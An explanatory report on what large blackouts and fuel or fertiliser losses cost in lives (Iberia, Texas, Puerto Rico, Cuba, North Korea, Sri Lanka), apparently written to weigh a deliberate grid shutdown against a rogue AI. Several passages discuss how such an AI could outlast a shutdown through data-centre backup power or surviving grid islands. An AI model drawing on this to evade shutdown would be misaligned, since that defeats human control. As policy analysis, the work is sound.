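Guesses about how many people would die without electricity vary enormously, but researchers have estimated the deaths after several real blackouts. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for most of a day in April 2025. Some Texans had no power for up to four days in February 2021. Some Puerto Ricans had none for almost 11 months after Hurricane Maria in September 2017.

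Grid operators in Texas deliberately cut power to millions of homes to save the rest of the grid, but nobody caused any of these three blackouts to stop an AI system. The death tolls are hard to compare because Texas was freezing and a hurricane had just wrecked much of Puerto Rico, so some of the people who died in both places would have died even if the power had stayed on.

### How the Iberian grid collapsed

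On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found no single cause, but most of the faults it identified concerned how Spain controlled voltage.

Voltage tends to rise when power lines carry little electricity, and power stations are supposed to help hold it down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants had fixed settings that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional power stations helped less than the rules required. Staff had to switch on other voltage-lowering equipment by hand, which took too long.

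Just before 12:33 p.m., a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation. Plants producing 727 MW around Badajoz disconnected 19 seconds later, and another 928 MW in five provinces followed almost immediately. Each loss raised the voltage further, which caused more plants to disconnect. The ordinary power lines to France and Morocco then disconnected. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

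Automatic systems in both countries cut off customers to protect the grid. This can work when there is too little generation, but it does not fix excessive voltage and can raise it further, as it did in Virginia in July 2026.

Power Peak Digest reported that Portugal's transmission grid was working again after almost 12 hours and Spain's after about 15 and a half. Many customers got their power back sooner. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the country's emergency medical services, reports that 55 per cent of the national supply had returned by 10:55 p.m. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said it had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 7 a.m. the next day.

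### Which services failed first

Trains, trams, lifts, traffic lights and card payments stopped at once, as Beck Peccoz reported in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (2025). So did telecoms equipment without batteries. Rescuers evacuated 35,000 passengers from stranded trains, according to Power Technology. Hospitals in Madrid and Catalonia used generators to look after critical patients and postponed routine work.

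Most home internet connections failed immediately because routers had no power. In *Sin Luz, Sin Internet* (2025), Belson of Cloudflare showed that internet traffic in Spain fell by 66 per cent in the first half hour. People switched to their mobile phones just as mobile companies were turning off equipment to save their batteries.

Those batteries last between two and eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Beck Peccoz put the typical limits at about two hours for mobile data and four for calls. In *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (2025), Kehoe analysed signal readings from phones in Portugal and found that networks differed a great deal. The share of users with no service was below 0.1 per cent before the blackout, passed 10 per cent within two hours and exceeded a third in the evening.

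| Portuguese network | Highest share of customers without service | How the network failed |
|---|---|---|
| DIGI | More than 90% | Almost all at once, within four hours, and for more than a day |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% | In steps as batteries ran out, with the peak after eight hours |
| NOS | Nearly 30% | Early, then little change until the power returned |
| MEO | Just over 16% | Later and less severely, because it had more batteries |

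Kehoe suspects that central equipment in DIGI's network failed along with its masts, which would explain why its customers stayed disconnected after the grid recovered. More batteries would not necessarily fix that, but the differences between the other companies suggest that ordinary spending on backup power can keep most phones working through a one-day blackout.

Portugal's emergency number worked from mobile phones that had a signal, but access from landlines was limited, according to Review Energy's *Portugal's critical sectors adopt renewable solutions in post-blackout recovery*. Some people therefore could not call an ambulance from home.

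Large data centres did much better than phones. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) write in *SPARC* that data centres in both countries switched to backup power and kept running. Traffic at four major internet exchange points still fell by between 33 and 70 per cent, presumably because many of the people and networks they connect had no electricity.

The Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that diesel generators at one major data centre began to break down hours into the blackout, and Beck Peccoz lists small data centres among the services that failed over time. Operators struggled to refuel their generators because filling stations had closed and traffic jams held up the tankers. A Spanish data centre that had only the 12 hours of fuel required by the industry standard and received no deliveries would have run out about four hours before the grid was fully back.

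A rogue AI in a data centre with enough backup power could therefore have kept running all day, while the people trying to find it had limited phone service and transport.

### How engineers restart a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity before they can produce any. A gas-fired station, for example, has to run pumps, fans and control systems, and normally takes the power for them from the grid. After a total outage, engineers must begin with the few stations that can start by themselves. This is a black start, and it goes roughly as follows:

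1. Operators open circuit breakers across the grid, so that the first power station does not have to supply everyone at once.
2. A station with its own starting supply begins to generate. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this because falling water turns the turbines and batteries can run the controls. Some gas turbines have a diesel engine to start them.
3. Operators connect this station to a larger one, which uses the electricity to start its own equipment. A long line with few customers can push the voltage too high, so they add lines one at a time.
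4. They reconnect customers in small blocks and raise generation to match. If a block is too large, the frequency falls and the stations may disconnect again.
5. Each working section of the grid is called an island. Engineers build several islands and join them once their voltage, frequency and timing match.
6. They start more power stations and reconnect the remaining customers.

The fourth step takes much of the time. If stations with a capacity of 200 MW are running and operators limit each block to 5 per cent of that, a common rule of thumb, they can add 10 MW at a time. That normally supplies about 10,000 homes, but after a long outage it may supply only half as many, because every refrigerator and heater in the block switches on at once.

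Spain could draw electricity from France and Morocco, whose grids were working, so it did not have to rely on black starts alone. It used these imports first, while Portugal began with two of its own power stations and later got help from Spain, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss* instead reports that hydroelectric black starts came first in both countries.

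Engineers had eight electrical islands running in Spain by 3:30 p.m., though some first attempts failed and some lines kept disconnecting. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some black-start power stations did not start, and that local grid companies and large customers had trouble communicating. The panel wants operators to test black-start stations every three years, and whenever they significantly change the stations' control or protection equipment.

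### Why a planned shutdown might be easier to reverse

Operators who deliberately shut down a grid could avoid some of these problems. They could lower generation and demand together, which would reduce the risk of damage, and record which breakers they opened. Before the shutdown, they could fill hydroelectric reservoirs, charge the batteries at substations and send crews to the stations that would restart the grid.

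They could also leave a few power stations running to supply hospitals, waterworks and other power stations. Engineers could then rebuild the grid outwards from these islands without a black start. This would probably save many hours, but no country seems to have tried it with its whole grid, so how much time it would save is a guess.

Leaving islands running would weaken the shutdown, because a rogue AI might have computers in one of them. Officials could switch off every island, but they would then need a black start. Spain drew on France's grid to restart, but no such help would be available if neighbouring countries had also shut down. A shutdown of several weeks would be harder still to reverse, because the batteries that run substations' breakers and communications usually last for hours, or a day or so at best. Crews would have to bring generators to many substations before the restart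 could begin.

A partial shutdown could also spread further than intended. Shreedhar and colleagues simulated the loss of the most central 5 per cent of Europe's high-voltage substations. This directly cut power to only 0.1 per cent of internet exchange sites, but the share rose to between 9 and 52 per cent once the grid split into pieces. The range is wide because each piece keeps running only if its generation and demand balance. The simulation assumes sudden failures, so careful operators might do better. But they would need to plan the cuts around the structure of the grid as well as the location of the AI.

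### Deaths in Spain and Portugal

Officials attributed eight deaths to the Iberian blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of them resulted from fires or carbon monoxide poisoning, which are common when people use generators, candles or improvised heaters indoors.

A count like this misses people who died because an ambulance came late or a nurse could not reach them. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, tried to include these deaths by comparing the actual number of deaths with the number expected without the blackout. They predicted the expected number using a statistical model trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, with adjustments for temperature, public holidays, COVID-19 and longer trends.

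Spain had 167 more deaths than the model predicted over three days, with a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 300. Nearly all of the excess deaths occurred in the two days after the blackout, and 98 of the 167 were among women aged 85 and over. In Portugal the excess was 6, with an interval of −65 to 73, so the study found no clear effect there.

An earlier analysis gave a similar but less certain result. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, used Spain's daily monitoring system and estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days. The interval ran from −35 to 330, so the result was also consistent with no effect. It was the twelfth-highest three-day excess among 162 days from the same season in six different years, so ordinary variation produces one at least as large about 7 per cent of the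 time.

The two studies analysed many of the same deaths, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their percentages are also hard to reconcile. Konstantinoudis and Riou describe their 167 deaths as an increase of 2.4 per cent, but 167 is nearly 5 per cent of the roughly 3,500 deaths that García-García and colleagues expected over three days.

How much longer these people would have lived is also uncertain. Over the whole week, estimated excess deaths in Spain fell to 72, with an interval of −202 to 319. Some very frail people may have died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or random variation over the extra days may have hidden a small effect. The blackout probably killed more people than the official eight, but the evidence does not support a precise number.

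Mild weather almost certainly helped. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research linking the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to a 25 per cent rise in non-accidental deaths and a 2019 typhoon blackout in Tokyo to an 11 per cent rise in all deaths over three days.

The blackout also interrupted electronic death reports to Spain's monitoring system for a few days. Officials who cut the power to stop an AI might therefore not know how many people were dying while they decided whether to restore electricity.

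### Texas: cutting off millions to save the grid

The Texas blackout is the closest of the three to a deliberate grid shutdown. In February 2021, severe cold raised heating demand and disabled power stations. Early on 15 February, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered local utilities to start disconnecting customers. At the worst point, the utilities had cut 20,000 MW of demand.

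When demand exceeded generation, the frequency of ERCOT's grid fell from the usual 60 hertz and stayed below 59.4 for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many more power stations would have disconnected to protect themselves, and the whole grid would probably have collapsed. The grid came within 4 minutes and 37 seconds of that limit, according to a joint report that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC published in November 2021.

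Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts so that each neighbourhood lost power only briefly. But the shortage was too large for that, and many of the circuits that stayed on served hospitals and other essential customers, so some homes had no electricity for days while others never lost it.

The gas and electricity systems made each other's problems worse. Gas-fired stations produce much of the electricity in Texas, and the wells, processing plants and compressors that supply them need electricity. The cold froze some of this equipment. When utilities began cutting power, they also disconnected gas facilities that their owners had not registered as essential. The power stations then received less gas, so ERCOT had less electricity to reconnect customers. The US Energy Information Administration reported that gas production in Texas fell by almost half in a few days. The federal investigators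 attributed about 44 per cent of power station failures across Texas and nearby states to freezing and 31 per cent to fuel problems.

A government planning a shutdown would need to identify and protect such fuel facilities first, or it could disable the power stations it needed for the restart. The Wall Street Journal reported that 9 of the 13 main black-start stations in Texas had trouble during the storm because of the cold or a lack of fuel. Texas also has only small connections to neighbouring grids, so it could not have relied on its neighbours as Spain relied on France. If the grid had collapsed completely, the blackout might have lasted for weeks.

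When the electricity failed, most households lost their heating immediately, because even a gas furnace usually needs an electric fan. Water failed later as pipes burst and treatment plants lost power. In a University of Houston survey of the area ERCOT serves, 69 per cent of residents said they had lost electricity, for an average of 42 hours, and 49 per cent said they had lost running water, for an average of 52 hours. About 26 million people live in that area, so roughly 18 million lost power.

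The Texas Department of State Health Services eventually counted 246 deaths. It relied on doctors and medical examiners to report a connection with the storm, and its own staff looked for others in death records. The causes were:

- exposure to cold: 161
- existing illness made worse: 25
- traffic accidents: 22
- carbon monoxide poisoning: 19
- fires: 10
- falls: 9

Traffic accidents and falls had more to do with ice than with the loss of power. Excluding them leaves 215 deaths, not all of which can be attributed to the blackout. Some of these people froze outdoors, and the published totals do not show how many of the others had lost electricity.

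The official count probably also missed many deaths. If a man with heart disease died in a freezing house, his death certificate might list only the heart disease. BuzzFeed News compared all deaths in Texas that week with the number expected and estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. This estimate can include deaths that doctors did not connect with the storm, but also deaths from cold that would have occurred with the power on. COVID-19 made the expected number harder to estimate. The outage's toll could therefore be below 702, though it was probably well above the number of deaths that the state could individually link to lost power.

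ERCOT was still right to cut off customers, since a total collapse would have been much worse. But hundreds of people probably died even though the operators kept the grid under control and could reverse every cut. A shutdown to stop an AI could also be deadly, even if it were just as controlled and reversible.

### Puerto Rico: months without power

Hurricane Maria severely damaged 80 per cent of Puerto Rico's power system and left the island almost completely without electricity. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that less than 20 per cent of the supply had returned after a month. In late December officials said that 55 per cent of customers had power, and the electricity company did not finish reconnecting homes until August 2018.

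Recovery took so long because the storm had destroyed poles, lines and towers across mountainous country. A planned shutdown would leave that equipment intact, so Puerto Rico is a better guide to what people suffer in a long outage than to how long restoring power would take. The comparison may be closer for an electromagnetic pulse, which would also damage equipment.

Power, telephones and water all failed when the storm hit, and telephones came back first. Researchers led by Nishant Kishore, a public health specialist at Harvard, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018. In the 102 days from the storm on 20 September to the end of December, the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile coverage. About 14 per cent of households could not get medicines, and nearly 10 per cent had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity.

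There are three well-known estimates of how many people died:

- **64.** The government's first official toll included only deaths that doctors or medical examiners had connected with the hurricane.
- **2,975.** Researchers at George Washington University, working for the Puerto Rican government, estimated the excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290.
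- **4,645.** The Harvard survey estimated the excess deaths up to the end of December 2017, with an interval of 793 to 8,498.

The first figure was far too low. The George Washington researchers found that many doctors did not know how to certify a death after a disaster, so death certificates often didn't mention the hurricane. In August 2018 the government adopted 2,975 as its official death toll.

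The Harvard interval is so wide because the survey found only 38 deaths. At the previous year's death rate, the same households would have had about 23, which leaves an excess of 15. A count of 38 could easily be about 12 higher or lower by chance, so the excess in the sample could be anywhere from 3 to 27. Scaled up to the whole island, that range becomes roughly 900 to 8,400 deaths, close to the published interval. News reports often gave the estimate of 4,645 without the interval, as though it were a count of actual deaths.

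The George Washington study used death records for the whole population, so it had much less of this kind of uncertainty. Its main difficulty was emigration. The population fell by about 8 per cent in the months after the storm, which should have reduced the number of deaths. Researchers who ignore the people who left will overestimate expected deaths and underestimate the excess. The study adjusted for emigration, but nobody had an exact record of who had left, and its interval may not cover all the uncertainty. Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard used death records up to the end of December and estimated 1,139 excess deaths, which is far below Harvard's central figure for nearly the same period but within Harvard's interval.

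None of these studies shows how many people died because the power was off. Floods, falling trees and collapsing houses killed some people directly, mostly in the first days. In the Harvard survey, families blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. A third of 2,975 would be about 1,000, but the sample was tiny and families may have misjudged the cause. Some of that care also failed because of blocked roads or damaged clinics rather than the power outage.

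The George Washington researchers found that the risk of death was still higher than normal in February 2018 for men aged 65 and over and for people in the poorest municipalities. Wind and floodwater cannot explain deaths five months after the storm, though damaged homes and lost income might. Loss of power and medical care probably accounts for a large share of the total, perhaps most of it.

### Comparing the death rates

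The death rates below use the whole population of mainland Spain (about 45 million), mainland Portugal (10 million), Texas (29 million) and Puerto Rico (3.3 million). Dividing by only the roughly 18 million Texans who lost power would make the rates for Texas about 60 per cent higher.

| Place | Longest outage | People who lost power | Source of estimate | Deaths | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
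| Spain | About 15.5 hours | About 45 million | Konstantinoudis and Riou | 167 (28 to 300) | 4 (1 to 7) |
| Portugal | About 12 hours | About 10 million | Konstantinoudis and Riou | 6 (−65 to 73) | No clear effect |
| Texas | About 4 days | About 18 million | State health department | 246 | 8 |
| Texas | About 4 days | About 18 million | BuzzFeed News | 702 (426 to 978) | 24 (15 to 34) |
| Puerto Rico | About 11 months | 3.3 million | First official toll | 64 | 19 |
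| Puerto Rico | About 11 months | 3.3 million | George Washington University | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) | 900 (810 to 1,000) |
| Puerto Rico | About 11 months | 3.3 million | Harvard survey | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) | 1,400 (240 to 2,600) |

The longer outages had higher death rates, but three events are too few to show how fast the rate rises with time. The counting method matters almost as much as the length of the outage. In Puerto Rico, the George Washington estimate is 46 times the first official toll. A government comparing the harm from a shutdown with the danger from an AI would need excess-death estimates, because counts of individually certified deaths could make a long blackout look far safer than it is.

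Even by the George Washington estimate, fewer than one Puerto Rican in 1,000 died. Some American politicians have predicted that a year without power would kill 90 per cent of the population, a share about a thousand times as large. Puerto Rico's experience shows that people can live for months without a public electricity supply if food, fuel and medicine keep arriving. Most deaths in the politicians' scenario would happen because those deliveries stopped, which the Puerto Rican blackout didn't test.

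Outside help reached all three places. France and Morocco supplied electricity to Spain. Other states and the federal government sent water, generators and other supplies to Texas. Ships and aircraft brought food, diesel and thousands of repair workers to Puerto Rico, and well over 100,000 people left for the mainland, where hospitals and shops were working normally. If the whole world lost power, no unaffected region would be left to send supplies or take people in. A months-long worldwide outage would probably kill a much larger share of people than Puerto Rico's did, but these cases cannot show how much larger.

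## Countries that lost fuel and fertiliser: Cuba, North Korea, Sri Lanka

Puerto Ricans went months without electricity, but ships kept bringing them food and diesel. Cuba, North Korea and Sri Lanka each lost much of the fuel or fertiliser that their farms needed. Cuba and North Korea lost theirs when cheap Soviet supplies ended around 1990, and Sri Lanka's government banned synthetic fertiliser in 2021. Cubans and Sri Lankans went hungry but avoided famine, while hundreds of thousands of North Koreans died. How much food people had to spare, who received it and how much came from abroad seem to have mattered at least as much as the size of the loss.

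### What oil, gas and electricity do for a harvest

Oil supplies most of the energy that farms use directly, mainly as diesel for tractors, harvesters and pumps. In 2023, oil products supplied 58.3 per cent of the energy used in farming and forestry in the European Union, electricity 15.1 per cent and natural gas 12.1 per cent, according to EU Reporter's *Agriculture and forestry energy use down 1.1% in 2023* (2025). The sector accounted for only 3 per cent of the EU's energy use.

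Growing grain takes little diesel per person. A mechanised wheat farm burns very roughly 100 litres per hectare a year. A hectare that yields 7 tonnes provides enough calories for about 30 people, so the field work takes a little over 3 litres per person. A country of 10 million could grow its grain with about 33 million litres, which would fit in one medium-sized tanker. A government that still had some fuel could therefore keep its tractors running by giving them priority. However, this calculation assumes well-fertilised fields and excludes the fuel used by lorries.

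Electricity pumps irrigation water, runs the fans that dry damp grain, and powers mills and cold stores. Some of these jobs are urgent, because rice can fail if it lacks water while flowering, and damp grain soon goes mouldy. Manufacturers also need oil, gas and electricity to make most pesticides.

The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, says producing and supplying food takes about 30 per cent of the world's available energy. About 70 per cent of that goes on transport, processing, storage and other steps after food leaves the farm. A city could therefore go hungry even after a good harvest if nobody could mill or deliver the grain.

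Natural gas matters mainly because factories use it to make fertiliser. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but most cannot use the nitrogen in the air. The Haber–Bosch process turns that nitrogen into ammonia, which plants can use. Factories react natural gas with steam to obtain hydrogen, then combine the hydrogen with nitrogen over an iron catalyst at high temperature and pressure. They turn much of the ammonia into urea, a solid fertiliser that is easier to transport.

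Ammonia production accounts for about 2 per cent of the world's final energy use, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ammonia Roadmap*. Just over 70 per cent of production uses natural gas, and most of the rest uses coal, especially in China. Oil and electricity together supply only 4 per cent of the industry's energy. Even so, a long blackout would probably stop most plants, because they need electricity for pumps and controls. The gas network needs electricity too, as the 2021 Texas blackouts showed.

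### How many people synthetic nitrogen feeds

Researchers usually estimate that synthetic nitrogen feeds between 40 and 50 per cent of humanity. Smil (1999), in *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture*, estimated that about 40 per cent of the world's dietary protein depended on it in the mid-1990s. About 85 per cent of the nitrogen in dietary protein came from cropland, and fertiliser supplied between 44 and 51 per cent of the nitrogen in harvested crops. Multiplying these shares gives Smil's estimate.

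This figure can't be converted directly into a number of people who depend on fertiliser, because people in rich countries eat more protein than they need. Smil therefore made a separate calculation for low-income countries, where most people ate little more than they needed. He estimated that fertiliser there was feeding at least 2.2 billion people, close to 40 per cent of the world's population in 1996.

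He checked the result by asking how many people the farming of 1900 could support:

- In 1900, farmers using almost no synthetic fertiliser fed 1.625 billion people from about 850 million hectares.
- The same methods on the 1.5 billion hectares farmed in 1999 would have fed about 2.9 billion, or 3.2 billion with food from grazing and fishing.
- That was 53 per cent of the population in 1999, on the poor diets of 1900.
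- On the average diet of 1999, it would have been about 2.4 billion people, or 40 per cent.

By this method, 47 to 60 per cent of people depended on modern farming. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of fertiliser alone, because it also includes gains from better seeds, irrigation and machinery.

*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008) assumes that those other improvements would have raised productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000 without extra nitrogen. On that assumption, fertiliser fed 44 per cent of people in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. Assuming a larger increase would lower both figures.

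Recent evidence that synthetic fertiliser feeds "half of humanity" is thinner than the frequent repetition of the claim suggests. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) applies the 2008 figure of 48 per cent to every later year. It notes that this agrees with Rosa and Gabrielli's separate estimate of 3.8 billion people in 2019.

Stopping fertiliser production would not necessarily starve half of humanity. Farmers feed a great deal of grain to animals, and people could eat it instead. Much of the fertiliser is also wasted. In 2005, farms used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen, while people's food contained only 17 million. Smil thought equal sharing and simpler diets could make up for harvests about 10 per cent smaller, but that synthetic ammonia would still have to supply at least a third of the nitrogen in crops.

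Manure could replace only part of the missing fertiliser. *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (Our World in Data, 2017) explains that there is so much manure today partly because farmers use synthetic nitrogen to grow animal feed. Farmers could plant more beans and other legumes, which take nitrogen from the air, but these usually yield less than cereals. In the first year, nitrogen left in the soil would make up for some of the loss, mostly in places where farmers had been using too much.

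### Cuba after 1990

Before 1990, Cuba sold sugar to the Soviet Union and its allies on generous terms and bought oil, food and fertiliser from them. When those governments fell, Cuba's foreign trade shrank by 80 per cent, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*, a study of Cuban children's health. The country had been importing about half its food. Peter Rosset and Medea Benjamin reported in *The Greening of the Revolution* (1994) that by 1992 oil imports had fallen by about half and fertiliser imports by about three quarters.

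*Impact of Energy Intake, Physical Activity, and Population-wide Weight Loss* found that Cubans' average food intake fell from 2,899 calories a day to 1,863 in five years, a drop of 36 per cent. The figures come from surveys in the cities of Havana and Cienfuegos, according to *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*, so they may not represent villages, where farmers could keep some of what they grew.

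Cubans also burned more calories, because they walked or cycled to work when buses had no fuel. *Psychological Changes following Weight Loss in Overweight and Obese Adults* puts the average weight loss across the population at 5.5 kilograms, though some accounts put it at 4 or 5.

Diets lacked vitamins as well as calories. From 1991, more than 50,000 people developed nerve damage that blurred their sight or numbed their hands and feet. Investigators blamed a shortage of B vitamins, made worse by smoking and alcohol. In 1993 the government began giving vitamin tablets to everyone, and the epidemic subsided. Tuberculosis, deaths from infections, and anaemia among infants and pregnant women also became more common.

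Old people in Cuba suffered most. Richard Garfield and Sarah Santana (1997) reported that the death rate among people aged 65 and over rose by about 15 per cent between 1989 and 1993. Cuba had roughly a million people of that age, and nearly 50,000 of them died in an ordinary year, so the rise amounts to about 7,000 extra deaths in 1993. A shortage of medicines in hospitals, rather than a shortage of food, may have caused some of these deaths.

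Deaths from diabetes and heart disease fell quickly between 1997 and 2002, and some researchers link this to the weight loss. Losing weight could have helped only because many Cubans had been well fed when the crisis began. A similar loss of calories would have killed many people who were already thin.

Cuba's ration system probably saved more lives than its city gardens or the oxen that replaced tractors, though accounts of the country's survival often concentrate on those. Rationing gave every household some of whatever food there was, with extra for children and pregnant women. The gardens and oxen helped, but the gardens grew mainly vegetables, which contain few calories. The government also broke up large state farms, let farmers sell surplus produce from 1994 and earned foreign currency from tourists. Relatives abroad sent money. Cuba never stopped importing food, and its warm climate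 meant people could grow crops all year and needed no fuel for heating.

### Cuba's blackouts since 2024

Cuba's grid collapsed completely in October 2024 after its largest power station failed, and it collapsed several more times over the following year. Cuba's power plants were old and short of fuel and spare parts. The fuel shortage became much worse in January 2026, when the United States cut off most of the island's oil and threatened tariffs on countries that supplied it.

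The first nationwide grid collapse under this blockade came on 16 March. Oppmann and Rios (2026), in *Trump muses over ‘taking Cuba’ as island’s power grid collapses*, reported that petrol cost as much as $9 a litre on the unofficial market and that people in the city of Morón had protested about electricity and food. The next day, about 55 per cent of customers in Havana and all of the city's health centres had power again. By July, Cuba had had three nationwide blackouts that year, and the third left 9.6 million people without power, according to Agence France-Presse's *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026).

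Cuba's grid collapsed on 18 September for at least the sixth time since January, according to CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026). Only one tanker, from Russia, had delivered fuel since the cut-off. Even when the grid was working, power cuts often lasted more than 30 hours, and they interrupted cooking and water supplies. A month later, The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026) counted eight national collapses that year. Outlets may differ over whether a collapse that spares part of the island counts as national.

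These reports describe hunger and dry taps but do not measure how much less people are eating or how many have died, so it is too early to compare this crisis with the 1990s. Cuba has also not lost all its fuel, since it produces some oil of its own, and it has been building solar farms. But electricity has failed far more often than in the 1990s, and oil was cut off more suddenly, so water and refrigeration may be bigger problems this time.

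### North Korea's famine

North Korea is mountainous and cold, with little good farmland and a short growing season. Its government tried to grow nearly all the country's food anyway, using tractors, large amounts of fertiliser and electric irrigation pumps. This supposed self-sufficiency depended on oil and spare parts from the Soviet Union and on oil and grain from China.

The Soviet government began demanding payment in hard currency, and by 1993 North Korea's imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of what it had imported from the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. China, which had made up part of the difference, cut its grain exports in 1994.

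The shortages then reinforced one another. Coal mines lacked parts and electricity, so they produced less coal, and power stations then generated less electricity. North Korea's fertiliser factories ran on coal and electricity rather than gas, and their output fell to a small fraction of capacity. Trains and lorries could not move the available coal and grain. UN missions in the late 1990s reported that about four fifths of the farm machinery was idle for lack of fuel, tyres and parts.

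Floods in 1995 and 1996 ruined fields, washed away stored grain and filled coal mines with water. The North Korean government blamed the famine on the weather, but food had been short for years. In 1991, officials were already urging people to eat only two meals a day.

Nobody knows exactly how far North Korea's harvest fell. South Korean estimates show grain output dropping by an eighth, from about 4 million tonnes a year around 1990 to about 3.5 million in the mid-1990s, while UN missions reported a steeper fall. A drop of an eighth would not normally cause mass starvation, but many North Koreans had no food to spare and their government handled the shortage badly.

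Most townspeople got their food through state rations, and when the state ran short of grain, many had no other legal way to get any. The government also cut how much grain farmers could keep, so farmers hid part of the harvest. The industrial north-east suffered especially badly, and Andrew Natsios, an American aid official, argued that the government had stopped sending grain there in 1994. The government did not appeal publicly for help until 1995. According to Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland's *Famine in North Korea* (2007), it bought less food abroad once foreign aid arrived, so the aid added less to the supply than donors intended.

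Estimates of the deaths vary more than tenfold:

| Source | Period | Deaths | Share of about 21 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean government | 1995–1998 | 220,000 | 1% |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) | 1993–2000 | 240,000–420,000 | 1–2% |
| Goodkind and West (2001) | 1995–2000 | 600,000–1 million | 3–5% |
| Good Friends, a South Korean aid group | Mid to late 1990s | 3 million or more | 14% or more |

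The highest estimates of the death toll in North Korea come from interviews with refugees. In a study published in 1999, Courtland Robinson and colleagues interviewed 440 North Koreans in China and found that their households' death rate rose from 28.9 per 1,000 people in 1995 to 56 in 1997, compared with a normal rate of about 6. If the whole country had suffered an extra 35 to 40 deaths per 1,000 people each year for three years, between 2.2 and 2.5 million people would have died. But most of the refugees came from one badly affected north-eastern province, and Robinson's team did not claim that they represented the country. Refugee surveys can also miss deaths, because they cannot include families in which everyone died.

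Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek derived their figures by comparing North Korea's 1993 and 2008 censuses. This method covers the whole population, but it relies on statistics from a government that had reasons to hide deaths, and on assumptions about how many people would have died without the famine. A toll in the hundreds of thousands, perhaps up to a million, seems most likely. Three million is hard to reconcile with the number of people counted in the 2008 census.

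### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

Sri Lanka provides the clearest evidence of the three about fertiliser, because its loss was a deliberate policy. President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's government banned imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in May 2021. It said it wanted to protect people's health, but it was also running out of foreign currency. Farmers had only weeks to prepare, and the country had far too little compost to replace the banned fertiliser.

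Officials relaxed the ban in stages and abandoned it in November, after about seven months. That was too late for much of the main rice crop, which most farmers sow in October and November. According to Sri Lanka's census department, the main season's harvest fell 37 per cent, from 3.06 million tonnes to 1.93 million. Farmers planted almost the same area, so lower yields explain nearly all of the drop.

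Production over the whole of 2022 was about 34 per cent lower than in 2021. This figure is less useful for judging the ban, because by the second season Sri Lanka had defaulted on its debts and farmers were also short of diesel. Even the main-season figure does not isolate the effect of losing nitrogen fertiliser, because farmers also lost weedkillers and insecticides, and some still had fertiliser left from earlier seasons. The loss might have been larger if the ban had lasted until those stocks and the nutrients in the soil ran out.

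By mid-2022, about 6.3 million people in Sri Lanka, nearly three in ten, lacked reliable access to enough food, according to the World Food Programme. In September, food prices were almost double what they had been a year earlier. But Sri Lanka avoided famine because it could import rice, and India and international lenders helped pay for supplies. Rice production recovered to about 4.5 million tonnes in 2023, most of the way back to its earlier level.

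### Why only North Korea had a mass famine

North Korea had the most deaths of the three countries but may have had the smallest fall in food production. Its harvest fell by an eighth, according to South Korean figures, while Sri Lanka's main rice harvest fell by more than a third and Cubans in two cities ate about a third less. These figures are not directly comparable, since the Cuban one measures what people ate and the others measure what farmers grew. But they support the economist Amartya Sen's argument in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people often starve because they have lost the means of getting food, even where food exists.

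Cubans began with nearly 2,900 calories a day, so most could survive losing a third. Many North Koreans were already on reduced rations. Winter also made the North Korean shortage worse, because people needed fuel for heat and could not quickly plant another crop.

Central control of the economy cannot be the whole explanation, because Cuba was also a one-party state that rationed food. Cuba's ration system kept working, and the government allowed private sales when rations were no longer enough. North Korea's rationing failed in whole provinces, and its government restricted travel and private trade, although illegal markets grew and probably saved many lives. Sri Lankans could buy food in ordinary markets, protest against the policy and get it reversed.

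Three countries are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered, but they suggest that a government planning a long shutdown should give distributing food as much attention as growing it. Distribution would be difficult if the shutdown also disabled the telephones, payment systems and lorries needed for it.

### Losing supplies everywhere at once

North Korea came closest to the combined loss that a grid-wide shutdown would cause, because it ran short of fuel, fertiliser and electricity at the same time. A worldwide shutdown could still be deadlier. North Korea kept some coal and hydroelectric power throughout, its shortages developed over several years, and from 1995 it received large shipments of foreign food, which a worldwide shutdown would largely rule out.

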